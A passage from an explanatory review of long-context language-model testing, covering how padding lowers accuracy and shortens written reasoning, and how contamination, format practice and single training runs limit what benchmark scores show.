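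Larger models' scores fell less. With 30,000 spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the variables without a mistake. On school mathematics, GPT-4o lost 7 points, while Gemini gained about 6. The researchers did not measure how well these models recited the input, and the models sometimes refused to repeat a long one. Their table lists identical figures for Claude on two tasks, so at least one of those rows is probably wrong.

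The title of *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) seems to contradict these findings. The paper adapts the needles without shared words to texts of 10,000 to 1 million characters. It also requires a model to cite the sentence that supports its answer, which catches a model that guesses the right name without finding the needle. Both diagnoses can be right, since Du and colleagues deliberately made the evidence easy to find and this test makes it hard.

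### Padding and written reasoning

Padding also affects models that write out their reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave olympiad mathematics problems to four such models, alone and together with other material. With the added material, accuracy dropped by 9% for both gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, by 12% for Qwen3.5-27B, and by 15% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The models also wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on average for the same problems.

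A model that cuts its reasoning short may start with a correct method and not finish applying it. This is an execution error only in a loose sense, because the model stops too early rather than getting a step wrong. Stopping early is another possible explanation for the frontier models' results on StateBench. If a long prompt leads a model to write fewer steps when the problem requires more, accuracy will fall even if the model can perform each update. Counting the updates each model wrote would show whether this happened.

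### When the training data are unknown

Testing length generalisation requires knowing how long the training texts were. For the Olmo models, the researchers know that 128,000 tokens is longer than any training text. The developers of Gemini, Claude and GPT do not publish enough detail for a tester to tell whether a prompt of 64,000 tokens is longer than any text these models were trained on. A good score at that length may only show that the models can handle lengths they saw in training.

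The models may also have seen the problems themselves in training. GSM8K, MMLU and HumanEval date from 2021, and copies are widespread on the internet. If a model has memorised some of the answers, its score without padding is too high, and the drop with padding may reflect disrupted recall rather than disrupted reasoning. Memorised answers cannot account for the whole effect, though, because the task of adding three variables uses freshly generated problems and produced some of the largest drops in the masked test.

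A related difficulty arises when a model can answer from general knowledge without using the text. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* includes problems in which a second needle contradicts common knowledge. For instance, if the text placed the Semper Opera House in the wrong city, a model that used the text would answer differently from one that relied on its training.

New problems do not help if the model has practised the format. Training on thousands of synthetic needles will improve a model's RULER score but may not improve anything else, as the difference between results in the RULER and spreadsheet formats suggests. A tester can reduce this risk by rewriting the same problems in several formats and reporting both the best and worst results.

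Comparing one model's scores across tiers is safer than relying on a single score. All four tiers of StateBench use the same formats and layout, so practice with a format should help on all of them. When a frontier model solves the aperiodic version of a problem but fails on the soluble version, familiarity with the wording cannot easily explain the difference. But the model has probably read far more plain assignments than long series of additions that wrap round, and testers cannot equalise that exposure.

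Finally, nobody can retrain a frontier model with 25 seeds, as Liu and colleagues did with their small transformers. Each frontier model is the result of one series of training decisions. The two 7-billion-weight Olmo models, a transformer and a hybrid, are also single runs, so a difference between them could come from the architecture or from chance. Results from even a carefully matched benchmark therefore apply only to the model tested, and a later version needs a new test.
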